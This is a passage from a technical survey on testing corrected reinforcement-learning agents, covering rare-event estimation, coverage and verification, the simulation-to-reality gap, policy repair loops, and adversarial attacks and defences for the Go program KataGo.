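4. Multiply the shares of runs that reached each level.

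If all the copies were independent, these 4,000 runs would give a standard error of about 21%. Ordinary testing would need about 435,000 deliveries for the same precision. The real error is larger because copies of the same run share their past. The method also depends on chance events after the copying, such as whether the person leaves the doorway, because without them all copies of a run would end in the same way.

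Splitting doesn't need weights, because every run follows the ordinary disturbance model. But it can miss failures that don't pass through the chosen levels. If the levels measure waiting time in doorways, the testers discard most runs in which the robot is about to miss a lift. Minutes behind schedule would be a better measure, since the robot falls behind whether it gets stuck in a doorway or misses a lift.

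A failure that happens suddenly has no intermediate levels. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether an agent had failed, so they had no such levels to use and rejected the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, a close relative of splitting. A robustness value can supply the levels if it falls gradually before a failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive proposals for systems that can fail in several ways.

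### The rate of newly broken episodes

After a correction, engineers want to know how often the corrected agent fails where the old one would have succeeded. They can run both agents in each scenario and change the estimator so that it counts only those cases:

B̂ = (1/n) × the sum of W(x) · C_new · (1 − C_old)

C_new is 1 if the corrected agent fails a test and 0 if it succeeds, and C_old is defined the same way for the old agent. Tests that both agents fail contribute nothing to the difference C_new − C_old, so a good proposal distribution avoids sampling them.

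Pairing alone can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose both robots fail in the same 1% of deliveries, and the corrected one also gets stuck in the doorway in another 1 in 20,000. If testers run the robots on separate deliveries and subtract the failure rates, chance variation in the 1% hides the difference. If they run both robots on the same deliveries, the shared failures cancel. The table shows how much testing is needed to measure the doorway's contribution with a standard error of 10%.

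| Method | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Separate ordinary episodes | about 790 million for each agent |
| Paired ordinary episodes | about 2 million pairs |
| Paired episodes, with the doorway in 10% of them | about 900 pairs |

This is a favourable case, because the two robots share all of their other failures. The results cancel less often if the two runs soon meet different disturbances. Suppose each robot fails in 1% of deliveries by chance. With unrelated random numbers, 0.99% of pairs will look broken even if the correction changed nothing, and about as many will look repaired. Testers should therefore report both the broken and repaired rates. The difference between them is the change in the overall failure rate, and its expected value doesn't depend on how the random numbers are paired.

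If the proposal changes only the starting state, or sets disturbances in advance for particular times and places, both agents face the same scenario and one weight is enough. An adversary that reacts to each agent may choose different disturbances once the runs diverge. The weight then has to be the joint probability of both disturbance sequences in ordinary operation divided by their joint probability under the proposal, because using only the corrected agent's weight would give a wrong rate.

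When both agents are deterministic, the correction can break only episodes in which the old agent visits a changed-action state. Testers can therefore use a proposal that draws ordinary episodes and keeps only these, giving all others a probability of zero without biasing the estimate. If 0.2% of ordinary episodes qualify, each test has a weight of 0.002. If the correction broke 10 of 200 such tests, the estimated rate of breaks is 10/200 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000.

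If too many episodes qualify, as with the retrained delivery robot, testers who use a failure predictor to choose among them could again miss the lift failure, so they would have to keep drawing some episodes at random.

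## What a search that finds nothing says about the untested states

When Lee and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing (AST) on ACAS X, the search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They could not tell whether those encounters were free of near-collisions or the search had missed some. Engineers who search a corrected agent for failures and find none have the same problem. They can still make claims about situations they didn't test, but every such claim depends on an assumption, and stronger claims require far more tests or a much simpler model.

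### Why the 3/n rule doesn't apply

The 3/n rule holds only for independent tests drawn from ordinary operation. An adaptive search violates both conditions because it picks each scenario based on earlier results, from a distribution that keeps changing.

The resulting error can go either way. Suppose a search runs all 1,000 tests in crowded lobbies because the delivery robot is slowest there. It would not find the doorway failure even with a million tests. Another search might put a person in a doorway in 10% of its tests. If the robot passed all of those, that would be much better evidence about doorways than 1,000 ordinary deliveries, which would probably include no such case. Engineers who want a valid bound can run ordinary episodes alongside the search and apply the rule only to the ordinary ones. With 1,000 ordinary episodes and 9,000 guided ones, the bound is 3 in 1,000, not 3 in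 10,000.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare this with the distinction in software engineering between directed testing, which looks for faults to fix, and operational testing, which samples from ordinary use to measure reliability. They argue that scenario-based testing of autonomous vehicles still lacks a rule for when to stop, and that the remaining risk is unknown even after a vast number of scenarios. The number of faults found is not a good measure of that risk. In a study they cite of large IBM systems, more than 60% of faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these might improve safety less than fixing a few common ones.

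An empty result is more reassuring when the search was likely to find a break if there was one. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a correction broke something. An empty result lowers that chance to 17% if the search finds such breaks 80% of the time, but only to 44% if it finds them 20% of the time. Engineers can estimate this detection rate by planting faults, for example by making copies of the robot stop at certain doorways, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate will be too high if the planted faults are easier to find than real breaks.

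### Guarantees in the limit

Some search algorithms are proven to succeed eventually. According to Lee and colleagues, the type of tree search they use converges to the best solution as the number of iterations increases. A rapidly-exploring random tree can also reach any point in the reachable search space, given infinitely many samples.

Random testing has a similar guarantee. If a failure has any probability p above zero, the chance of missing it in n tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, approaches zero as n grows. So the guarantee doesn't show that a search is better than random testing, or how close the search has come after a given number of tests.

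This can take AST a very long time. If a near-collision requires a one-in-a-million disturbance in the first step, the tree search, with the settings Lee and colleagues used, would be expected to draw one only after about 26 million iterations. They ran 2,000 per encounter. Longer episodes make the problem worse, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even with ten possible disturbances per step, a 50-step episode has 10⁵⁰ paths.

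### Covering combinations

Testers can make a more useful claim about a finite set of tests if they describe each scenario with parameters, such as door width and number of people, and show that the tests include every combination of values for any t of those parameters. With m parameters that take v values each, the full grid has vᵐ cells. The number of combinations of t values is C(m, t) · vᵗ, where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the m parameters. The table shows these counts for ten values per parameter.

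| Parameters | Cells in the full grid | Pairs of values | Triples of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 4,500 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 19,000 | 1,140,000 |

*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) uses the same formula to set an upper limit on the number of tests needed. Far fewer are needed in practice, because one test with ten parameters covers 45 pairs. A carefully arranged set of 121 tests can cover all 4,500 pairs.

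*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses such sets, known as covering arrays, to test simulated cars. It cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures, but warns that a fault may depend on more conditions than the tests combine.

Covering all pairs of values is only weak evidence against a break that needs three conditions. Suppose the corrected robot gets stuck only if a person is standing still, the door is narrow and the parcel is large. These three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, so 121 tests leave at least 879 of them untested. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 1,000 tests, and covering every combination of four takes at least 10,000. The 90% figure comes from ordinary software, and it may not hold for a neural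 network, which combines all of its inputs at once.

Continuous quantities cause another difficulty because testers must first reduce them to a finite set of values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. If door widths come in steps of 10 centimetres, a test at 90 represents every width from 85 to 95, although the robot might fit through at 91 and get stuck at 88. Zhao and colleagues give the arbitrariness of such divisions as one reason to doubt coverage figures. Even full coverage doesn't give a failure rate, because some cells come up far more often than others in ordinary operation.

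### Counting behaviours seen only once

If testers group episodes by behaviour, they can also estimate how much behaviour they haven't seen yet. For the delivery robot, they might group episodes by where it stopped longest and for how long. A discovery curve plots the number of different behaviours seen against the number of episodes run. If the curve has become almost flat, further episodes will rarely show a new behaviour.

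The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on this:

P(next episode shows a new behaviour) ≈ f₁ / n

Here, n is the number of episodes and f₁ is the number of behaviours that occurred exactly once. If 12 behaviours occurred once in 4,000 independent episodes, the estimate is 12/4,000, or 0.3%. This is because if we set aside each episode in turn and look for its behaviour in the other 3,999, it is missing in exactly 12 cases.

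*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software fuzzing. A new kind of failure is a new behaviour, so the next test is no more likely to reveal one than to reveal any new behaviour. In one example, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day.

If the robot didn't fail in any of its 4,000 ordinary episodes, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.075% on its failure rate, which is tighter than 0.3%. But that bound covers only behaviour that meets the failure condition. The Good–Turing estimate also covers behaviour that nobody wrote a requirement for, such as blocking a lift door, so it is a better guide to whether more episodes are worth running.

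The estimate depends on how finely testers distinguish behaviours. If they record the exact position of every person, each episode is unique and the estimate is 100%. If they record only whether the parcel arrived on time and it always has, the estimate is zero, although the robot could still get stuck in a doorway. The formula doesn't contain the number of parameters, but a scenario with more parameters usually has more behaviours to tell apart, so testers need more episodes to bring the estimate down.

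An adaptive search distorts the estimate because its tests aren't independent. When a fuzzer finds an unusual episode, it saves the starting state and alters it, so the same behaviour soon recurs. If this happens to 10 of the 12 behaviours that had occurred only once, the estimate falls to 0.05%, although the testers have learned nothing about the rest of the building. The chance of finding a particular error also rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this effect adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and introduce two classes of estimators to deal with it.

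The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. One fuzzing test runs many pieces of code, so a single unusual test can add many items to the count. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) reports an estimator with a fifth of Good–Turing's median error. A tester who waited for the estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would waste seven times as much time with Good–Turing as with the new estimator.

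Even a correct estimate of this kind gives the fuzzer's chance of finding something new, not the failure rate in ordinary use. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore defines the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, assuming the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. That makes sense for security, because attackers search too. Most people who meet a delivery robot don't try to make it fail, so its engineers should compute the estimate from ordinary episodes.

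### Bounds from smoothness

If small changes to a scenario can only have small effects, a single test can rule out failures in all similar scenarios. Suppose the robustness value ρ, the margin by which an episode meets a requirement, can't change by more than L per unit of distance between scenarios:

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ L · distance(x, y)

Suppose the safety margin differs between any two scenarios by at most L times the distance between them. Then a test with a margin of r rules out violations in every scenario closer than r/L to the tested one. For example, a robot might pass a person with 0.4 metres to spare. If the margin changes by at most 2 metres for each metre the person's starting point moves, the robot meets the requirement for every starting point less than 0.2 metres from the tested one.

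This claim is stronger than one about coverage, but it needs as many tests as a full grid. Suppose every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each test rules out violations within 0.05 in each direction. Testers then have to test every combination of ten values per parameter, which takes 100 tests for two parameters and 10 billion for ten.

Testers also rarely know L. The steepest change they have observed only shows that L is at least that large. An agent that chooses between distinct actions may have no such limit. If a person stands one centimetre further into the doorway, the corrected robot may wait instead of edging past, and its spare time may drop from two minutes to minus three. The assumption is therefore most likely to fail near the kind of break the testers are looking for.

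A surface fitted to the test results replaces the fixed limit with a probability. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that is common in Bayesian optimisation, predicts the robustness value of an untested scenario as a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. The chance of a violation is then

P(ρ < 0) = Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is 0.4 and σ is 0.2, the chance is about 2.3%. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, present a family of algorithms that combine a search for failures with probabilistic guarantees.

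A guarantee of this kind depends on how accurate the fitted surface is. If every test so far gave similar results, the model will predict similar results between them, possibly with low uncertainty, even if a narrow region of failures lies there. Bayesian optimisation, which relies on such a surface, did worse than random sampling on one requirement in the 2026 falsification competition, though it may have had fewer simulations available. The model's uncertainty also returns to its initial level far from any test, so testers again need an enormous number of tests when there are many parameters.

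### Checking every state of a model

Verification can prove that a model contains no failures. If the model has a finite number of states, a computer can calculate the probability of failure F(s) from each one:

F(s) = sum over all next states s′ of P(s′ | s) · F(s′)

P(s′ | s) is the probability that the agent and its environment move from s to s′. F is 1 in every failure state and 0 in every state where the task is complete. If episodes have a time limit, the computer can calculate F backwards from the last step. Doing this for both the old and the corrected agent gives F_old and F_new for every state, and therefore a complete list of the model's broken states.

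Lee and colleagues point out that exhaustive methods guarantee their results for the entire model but have difficulty with large and complex state spaces. A small model of the doorway might have 100 positions for the robot, 5 speeds, 100 positions for a person who is either walking or standing still, and 60 values for the time left. This gives 6 million states, which an ordinary computer can handle. Each additional person multiplies the number by 200, so a model with three people has 240 billion states.

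In the simplified highway game that Eniser and colleagues used, computing the right answer for every test state revealed about seven times as many bugs as one random seed per state could have. Verification has also found failures in learned agents that fuzzing had missed. Lee and colleagues note that for larger systems, engineers often use simplified models or check only part of the system. Some use automated theorem provers, which can handle continuous motion without listing every state. But if a prover doesn't find a proof, the engineers still don't know whether the system is safe.

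One way to simplify a model is to merge similar states. If a merged state allows every move that any of the original states allowed, the smaller model contains every path of the larger one, so a proof that the smaller model has no failures also applies to the larger one. The smaller model may also contain paths that the larger one doesn't, so engineers have to use the simulator to check any failure they find in it. For a neural network, they also need to know every action it might output in any of the original states that were merged. This may be feasible if the network's inputs are a few distances and speeds, but it is much harder for camera images.

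A small correction makes the task easier. If the original and corrected agents are both deterministic, the correction can't break an episode unless it changes an action, so engineers only have to start the check from states where the two agents act differently. They still have to follow everything that can happen afterwards.

### What every claim takes for granted

These claims hold only for the chosen failure condition. If that condition includes no time limit, a verifier can even prove that a robot stuck in a doorway is safe.

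Combination coverage and proofs that failure is impossible also depend on the disturbance model. They don't need its probabilities, but the model must include every disturbance that can happen. If simulated people never stand still, neither method shows whether the agent would fail around a person who does.

The budget matters for every method except a completed proof, because a longer search might find what a shorter one missed.

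More testing of the same kind can't reveal a mistake in the simulator, because every test contains the same mistake. Engineers need physical trials to find it.

### How often simulated results hold in reality

A simulator can mislead testers by producing failures that don't occur in reality or by missing failures that do. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these errors false alarms and false confidence. They reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported how often the vehicle passed its tests or a human had to take over. Many of the others compared images or trajectories, which doesn't show whether a test would have the same result on a real road.

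In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) measured both kinds of error on a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. They searched for patches of noise that make the robot leave its track when added to the camera image. They then tried 60 of these patches on the real robot and compared each result with two simulated runs.

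| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot failed, the real one nearly always failed too. But the real robot also failed in 28 (47%) of the 59 comparisons in which the simulated one was safe. This rate is high partly because the search had selected perturbations likely to cause trouble, and the real robot failed in 72% of all comparisons. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which probably accounts for some of the failures the simulation missed. The 120 comparisons are not independent, since each real result counts twice.

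In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a small car. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used depth measurements to detect obstacles and plan a path. The researchers also drove the real car with virtual objects added to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or off the road.

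| System and test | Simulation | Real car, virtual objects | Real car, real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth system, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation was wrong in both directions, and in the first two tests it ranked the systems in the wrong order. It could also misrank an old agent and its corrected version, although two such similar agents are less likely to react differently to a flaw in the simulator. When the researchers gave the depth system the exact positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the real failures came from detecting obstacles, which the simulator made too easy. The tests were few and used only one car,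 but the results with virtual objects suggest that real sensor data matters a great deal.

Full-size vehicles show a similar pattern. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), engineers repeated two simulated failures on a test track, and 5 of 8 runs were unsafe. Of the runs that simulation had rated safe or marginally safe, 93.3% were safe on the track, but in one of them the car came within 1.94 metres of a collision, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

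Robot arm programs that succeed in simulation don't always work on a real robot either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system whose programs solved ten tasks in simulation and eight of those on the real robot. The same review notes that researchers rarely measure how often simulated successes carry over to real robots.

Some simulated failures may result from errors in the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined 2,060 episodes of a robot benchmark for errors in how the simulator handles contact between objects. Such errors occurred in 52 of the 190 failures (27%) but only 28 of the 1,870 successes (1.5%). The errors didn't necessarily cause the failures, but the difference suggests that they often contributed.

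Running the same scenario in several simulators can filter out some false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a real defect if it occurs in all three simulators used. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't show that they match reality, since they may all leave out the same thing.

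Practitioners seem to find simulation useful but not sufficient. Those interviewed for *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) recognised the simulated failures as ones they had seen in real robots, but one would still repeat the tests in the real world. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test autonomous vehicles, a participant said that a model can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's computer. Engineers who convert a corrected agent this way should search the converted version, because the conversion is another change that could cause failures.

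Engineers with time for a few physical trials should use some of them to test scenarios that the corrected agent passed in simulation, ideally by a small margin, rather than using them all to confirm simulated failures. Only trials of passed scenarios can show that the agent fails where the simulation predicted success.

Testers can also use the old agent's real-world logs to check the simulator. If the old robot got past a person in a real doorway but gets stuck in a simulation of the same situation, the simulator probably models doorways incorrectly. The logs don't cover situations that only the corrected robot creates, such as waiting behind someone for five minutes. A simulated person may stand there until the delivery fails, while a real one might notice the robot after ten seconds and step aside.

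## What happened when corrected agents were searched again

A few research groups have corrected an agent and then searched the new version for failures, and most found some. Such a failure may be an old fault the correction left in place or a new one it created. Running both versions under the same conditions would show which, but published results rarely include these paired runs for every failure. They often still allow a partial answer.

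### Correcting a policy made of decision trees

Cascioli and colleagues built a loop that finds faults, corrects them and searches again. The work appears to exist only as a manuscript so far. Their policies are ensembles of 20 decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether the speed is below some value. The results lead to a leaf, which stores one number for each action. The policy adds up the numbers from the 20 leaves that a state reaches and takes the action with the highest total. The loop has four steps:

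1. Run the policy from up to 10,000 starting states, with the random outcomes biased towards failure, and keep the runs that fail.
2. Find the faults on these runs, which are the actions that led from a safe state to an unsafe one.
3. Change the leaf values so that the policy takes a different action in every faulty state found so far.
4. Repeat until no new faults turn up, then run a verifier. If it finds another unsafe run, go back to step 2.

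Step 3 should change the policy as little as possible. If ν stands for the old leaf values and ν′ for the new ones, the problem is to

minimise Σ |ν′ − ν| subject to T′(s, a) < max over b ≠ a of T′(s, b), for every fault (s, a)

T′(s, a) is the new total for action a in state s. If two faulty states reach exactly the same leaves but need different actions, no leaf values can work, so the method adds a tree that separates them. The extra tree was necessary only in a logistics task modelled on one at Airbus.

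The condition rules out the faulty action but doesn't specify which action should replace it. If the replacement is also unsafe, a later round can correct it. The loop searches only for safety failures, so it doesn't correct a replacement that is safe but useless, such as waiting forever.

### How a fix spreads through shared leaves

Any weight in a neural network may affect the action in a given state, while a tree ensemble uses only one leaf per tree. Many other states reach the same leaf, though, so changing it to fix one state also affects them.

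Suppose the delivery robot's policy consisted of two trees. The first has a single leaf for all states with a person nearby. The second has separate leaves for people walking and people standing still. The table shows made-up totals before and after a fix that raises the value of waiting by 0.25 in the shared leaf.

| Situation | Going | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking past | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
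| Person standing in a doorway | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The robot was wrong to go when the person was walking, and the fix corrects this. But the robot now also waits behind a person who stands in a doorway. Raising the value of waiting in the leaf for walking people would have corrected the first fault without causing this new one. The two changes are equally small, so minimising the size of the change doesn't determine which one is chosen.

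When there are several faults, the correction tends to change leaves that the faulty states share. If ten faulty states reach the same leaf in one tree but ten different leaves in the other, one change to the shared leaf can fix them all, whereas the other tree would need ten changes. This helps if the faults have a common cause, because the fix then also covers similar states that the search never tried.

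Trees make it easier to find where an edit could have done damage. The original trees in these experiments were at most five tests deep, so at most five inequalities describe all the states that reach a given leaf. If both agents are deterministic and run with the same random numbers, testers can skip every episode in which the old agent never reaches an edited leaf.

### Safer policies that sometimes went in circles

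To measure how much the fixes spread to other states, Cascioli and colleagues also corrected each fault by adding a tree that penalises the faulty action only in the exact state where it occurred.

They then tested the policies from 10,000 starting states that the loop had not used. Five tasks had fewer than 10,000 possible starts, so the loop and the test both used all of them. A start counts as unsafe if the policy can fail from there under some random outcome. Where checking every outcome was impractical, they sampled 100 runs from each start.

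The table shows six of the tasks. "Loop" is the full method, and "isolated" is the version with one extra tree per fault. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Unsafe starts: before | Loop | Isolated | Runs reaching the goal: before | Loop | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, first version | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 92.8 |
| Blocksworld, second version | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | 92.7 |
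| Following a car | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| Truck, long one-way road | 100.0 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 4.7 |
| Truck, short icy two-way road | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Truck, long icy two-way road with parking | 70.4 | 12.3 | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nineteen of the 21 tasks produced a corrected policy, and the share of unsafe starts fell in 18 of them. The other task has no safe policy because the truck may slide past its packages on the ice. Verifiers proved six of the final policies safe. The fixes alone usually achieved little, so most of the improvement came from states where the loop had never found a fault.

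Goal-reaching held steady or improved in 16 of the 19 tasks, although in three of those 16 the policy never reached the goal before or after correction. An improvement makes sense, since a policy that crashes can't reach its goal.

The exceptions include both versions of Blocksworld, a task about stacking blocks, where the corrected policies started to go in cycles. The isolated fixes ruled out the same faulty actions and left goal-reaching at about 93%, so the damage almost certainly came from the way the other fixes spread. In the second version, spreading the fixes removed the last 0.9% of unsafe starts but lowered goal-reaching by 55 percentage points. A verifier proved the first corrected Blocksworld policy safe, because cycling isn't a safety failure.

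Goal-reaching also fell on the short icy road, although Cascioli and colleagues call Blocksworld the only exception. Fuzzing alone stopped finding new faults there while 29.3% of starts were still unsafe, and 20.4% of runs reached the goal. Adding verification removed all the unsafe starts, but only 13.8% of runs then reached the goal, fewer than before any correction. This was the only task in which verification reduced the share of unsafe starts further.

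The manuscript gives only overall shares, so it doesn't say how many safe starts became unsafe. The shares do put limits on that number. If a share b of starts was unsafe before the correction and a share a afterwards, then

max(0, a − b) ≤ share that went from safe to unsafe ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

In the car-following task, no tested start was unsafe after the correction (a = 0), so the correction made none of them unsafe. On the long one-way road, every start was already unsafe before the correction (b = 100%), so it could not make a safe start unsafe. The long icy road with parking is the only task where more than 0.3% of starts could be newly unsafe. There, 29.6% of starts were safe before the correction and 12.3% were unsafe after it, and all of that 12.3% could have been safe before.

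The same limits apply to reaching the goal. In the second version of Blocksworld, at least 54.5% of runs must have changed from success to failure. On the short icy road, between 3.4% and 17.2% did. Running the old and corrected policies in pairs would have given the exact numbers.

### Retraining on examples of safe play

In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) corrected neural networks that play Super Mario Bros. They tested each agent at boundary states, where a wrong action can soon lead to a lost life. Where the agent failed, they collected examples of successful play near that state from recordings that a fuzzer had generated. They mixed these examples into the agent's own experience, gradually raising their share to half to avoid an abrupt change in the training data, and trained the agent for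 another 5,000 episodes. They then ran the tests again, replacing 1% of the agent's actions with random ones.

In level 4 of the game, the first correction made the agent less safe overall. It fixed most of the targeted failures, but the agent now failed other tests. Both the old and corrected agents took the same tests, so the new failures are direct evidence that the correction created faults. Tappler and colleagues then corrected the agent again, using both the old and the new failures. After this second correction, the agent failed only one test, in three of five repetitions.

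Level 3 shows the limits of a fixed set of tests. The first correction brought test failures close to zero, but the agent still earned little reward because it kept failing at a point that no test covered. This failure may predate the correction, since the original agent had never learned to play the level well and may have failed at the same point or seldom reached it. Tappler and colleagues added examples from that part of the level and corrected the agent again, which raised the reward and kept test failures low.

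The uncorrected agent also received 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training. This extra training didn't make the agent safer in level 3 and could make it less safe in level 4, so more training alone would not have had the same effect as the corrections. However, each comparison started from a single trained agent, which was corrected five times.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross rooms that contained lava. After one correction, it failed an average of 0.62% of the tests. The improvement is hard to measure because the earlier failure rate is 16% in the text, but the accompanying chart's scale ends at about 3%.

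*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) adds failures to training from the start instead of correcting a finished agent. It compares ten ordinary training runs for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, with ten runs that included states where tests had found bugs. When the highest-scoring policies from each run were compared, those trained with the bug states earned more reward in nine of ten comparisons but had fewer bugs in only seven. Training on known failures seems to help on average, but a new search is needed to tell whether it helped in a particular case.

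### Agents that keep learning after release

Some agents continue to learn in use, so their behaviour can change without anyone deciding to correct it. In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) measure how far such an agent can adapt to a changed environment and whether it then gets worse in the original one, which they call regression.

In one example, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a perfect episode earns 500 points. A tool called AlphaTest changes something about the task, such as the weight of the cart, and lets the trained agent keep learning. The agent has adapted if it averages at least 380 points on the changed task. AlphaTest then returns it to the original task, where an average below 450 counts as a regression. Since training involves chance, the tool repeats the process with different random seeds and records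 how many of the adapted agents regressed.

Each test takes several training runs, so AlphaTest must choose its tests carefully. It might double the weight of the cart from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 until the agent can no longer adapt. If the agent adapts to 4 but not to 8, AlphaTest tries 6, then 5 or 7, and continues until the nearest success and failure differ by about 5%. If two things vary, such as the weights of the cart and the pole, many such pairs trace the boundary between success and failure on a map. AlphaTest estimates the rest of the map from the nearest tested points.

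A second map shows where agents that adapted successfully also regressed. Biagiola and Tonella note that the boundary of adaptation is usually continuous, but the regression map is often discontinuous. Testers therefore can't assume that a smaller adaptation is safer than a larger one. They may also miss a patch of regressions, because the search follows the boundary of adaptation and estimates the results between the points it tests.

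The average score can also hide failures. An agent that scores 500 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest averages 450, so it would pass the regression test even if adapting had caused those failures.

Engineers could draw similar maps for a correction whose strength they can vary. For the delivery robot, the axes could be how much it slows down near people and how close people have to be before it slows down. One map would show which settings prevent the robot from passing people too fast, and the other would show which settings also make it get stuck. Because the doorway failure is so rare, the second map would need targeted tests at each setting.

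### KataGo and its defences

The most thorough attacks on corrected agents have been in the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits, and at 64 visits KataGo already plays better than any human.

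Tony Wang and colleagues had trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of its own groups, then captures the ring. KataGo apparently misjudges how safe a ring-shaped group is. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this attack:

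- **Training on known positions:** KataGo's developer had begun to start a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. In each defence round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary.
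- **A different network:** They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the type of network caused the weakness.

The first defence stopped the original adversary completely, and the second nearly did. But an attack that the training was designed to defeat is a weak test of a correction, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the defended versions. The table shows how often these won. Its first row is an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who had trained their own adversary further against the May 2023 version.

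| Version | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
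| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More visits make KataGo stronger, so win rates at different settings aren't directly comparable. The defences gave some protection at high visit counts. The separately trained adversary won most games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts too. Still, training the new adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the KataGo version it attacked.

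The vision transformer's results help explain why the corrections to KataGo failed, although it was not one of those corrections. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The type of network is therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. An opponent with the same weakness never exploits it, so training does little to correct it.

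Over the experiment's nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A team that uses only as much computing to test a correction as to make it could easily miss attacks of this kind.

The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, although the paper by Tseng and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in April 2025, so the win rates don't measure how well later networks resist attack.

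### Old weaknesses in Go and new ones

The ring weakness existed before anyone tried to correct it, and the variants found in the nine-round experiment were also mostly weaknesses that KataGo already had. Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every version of KataGo, and adversaries generally also beat versions earlier than the one they had trained against. The adversaries probably weren't just reusing older attacks, because by the end of each training round their training data no longer contained games from the round before. Each defence therefore removed little more than the variants it had trained on.

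These variants look much alike to a human player. They differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, and a person who can defend against one can defend against the others. Fixing one variant did not fix them all, though a tester could reasonably have expected it to. Searching for variants of a corrected fault is therefore a good first test, before searching for unrelated faults.

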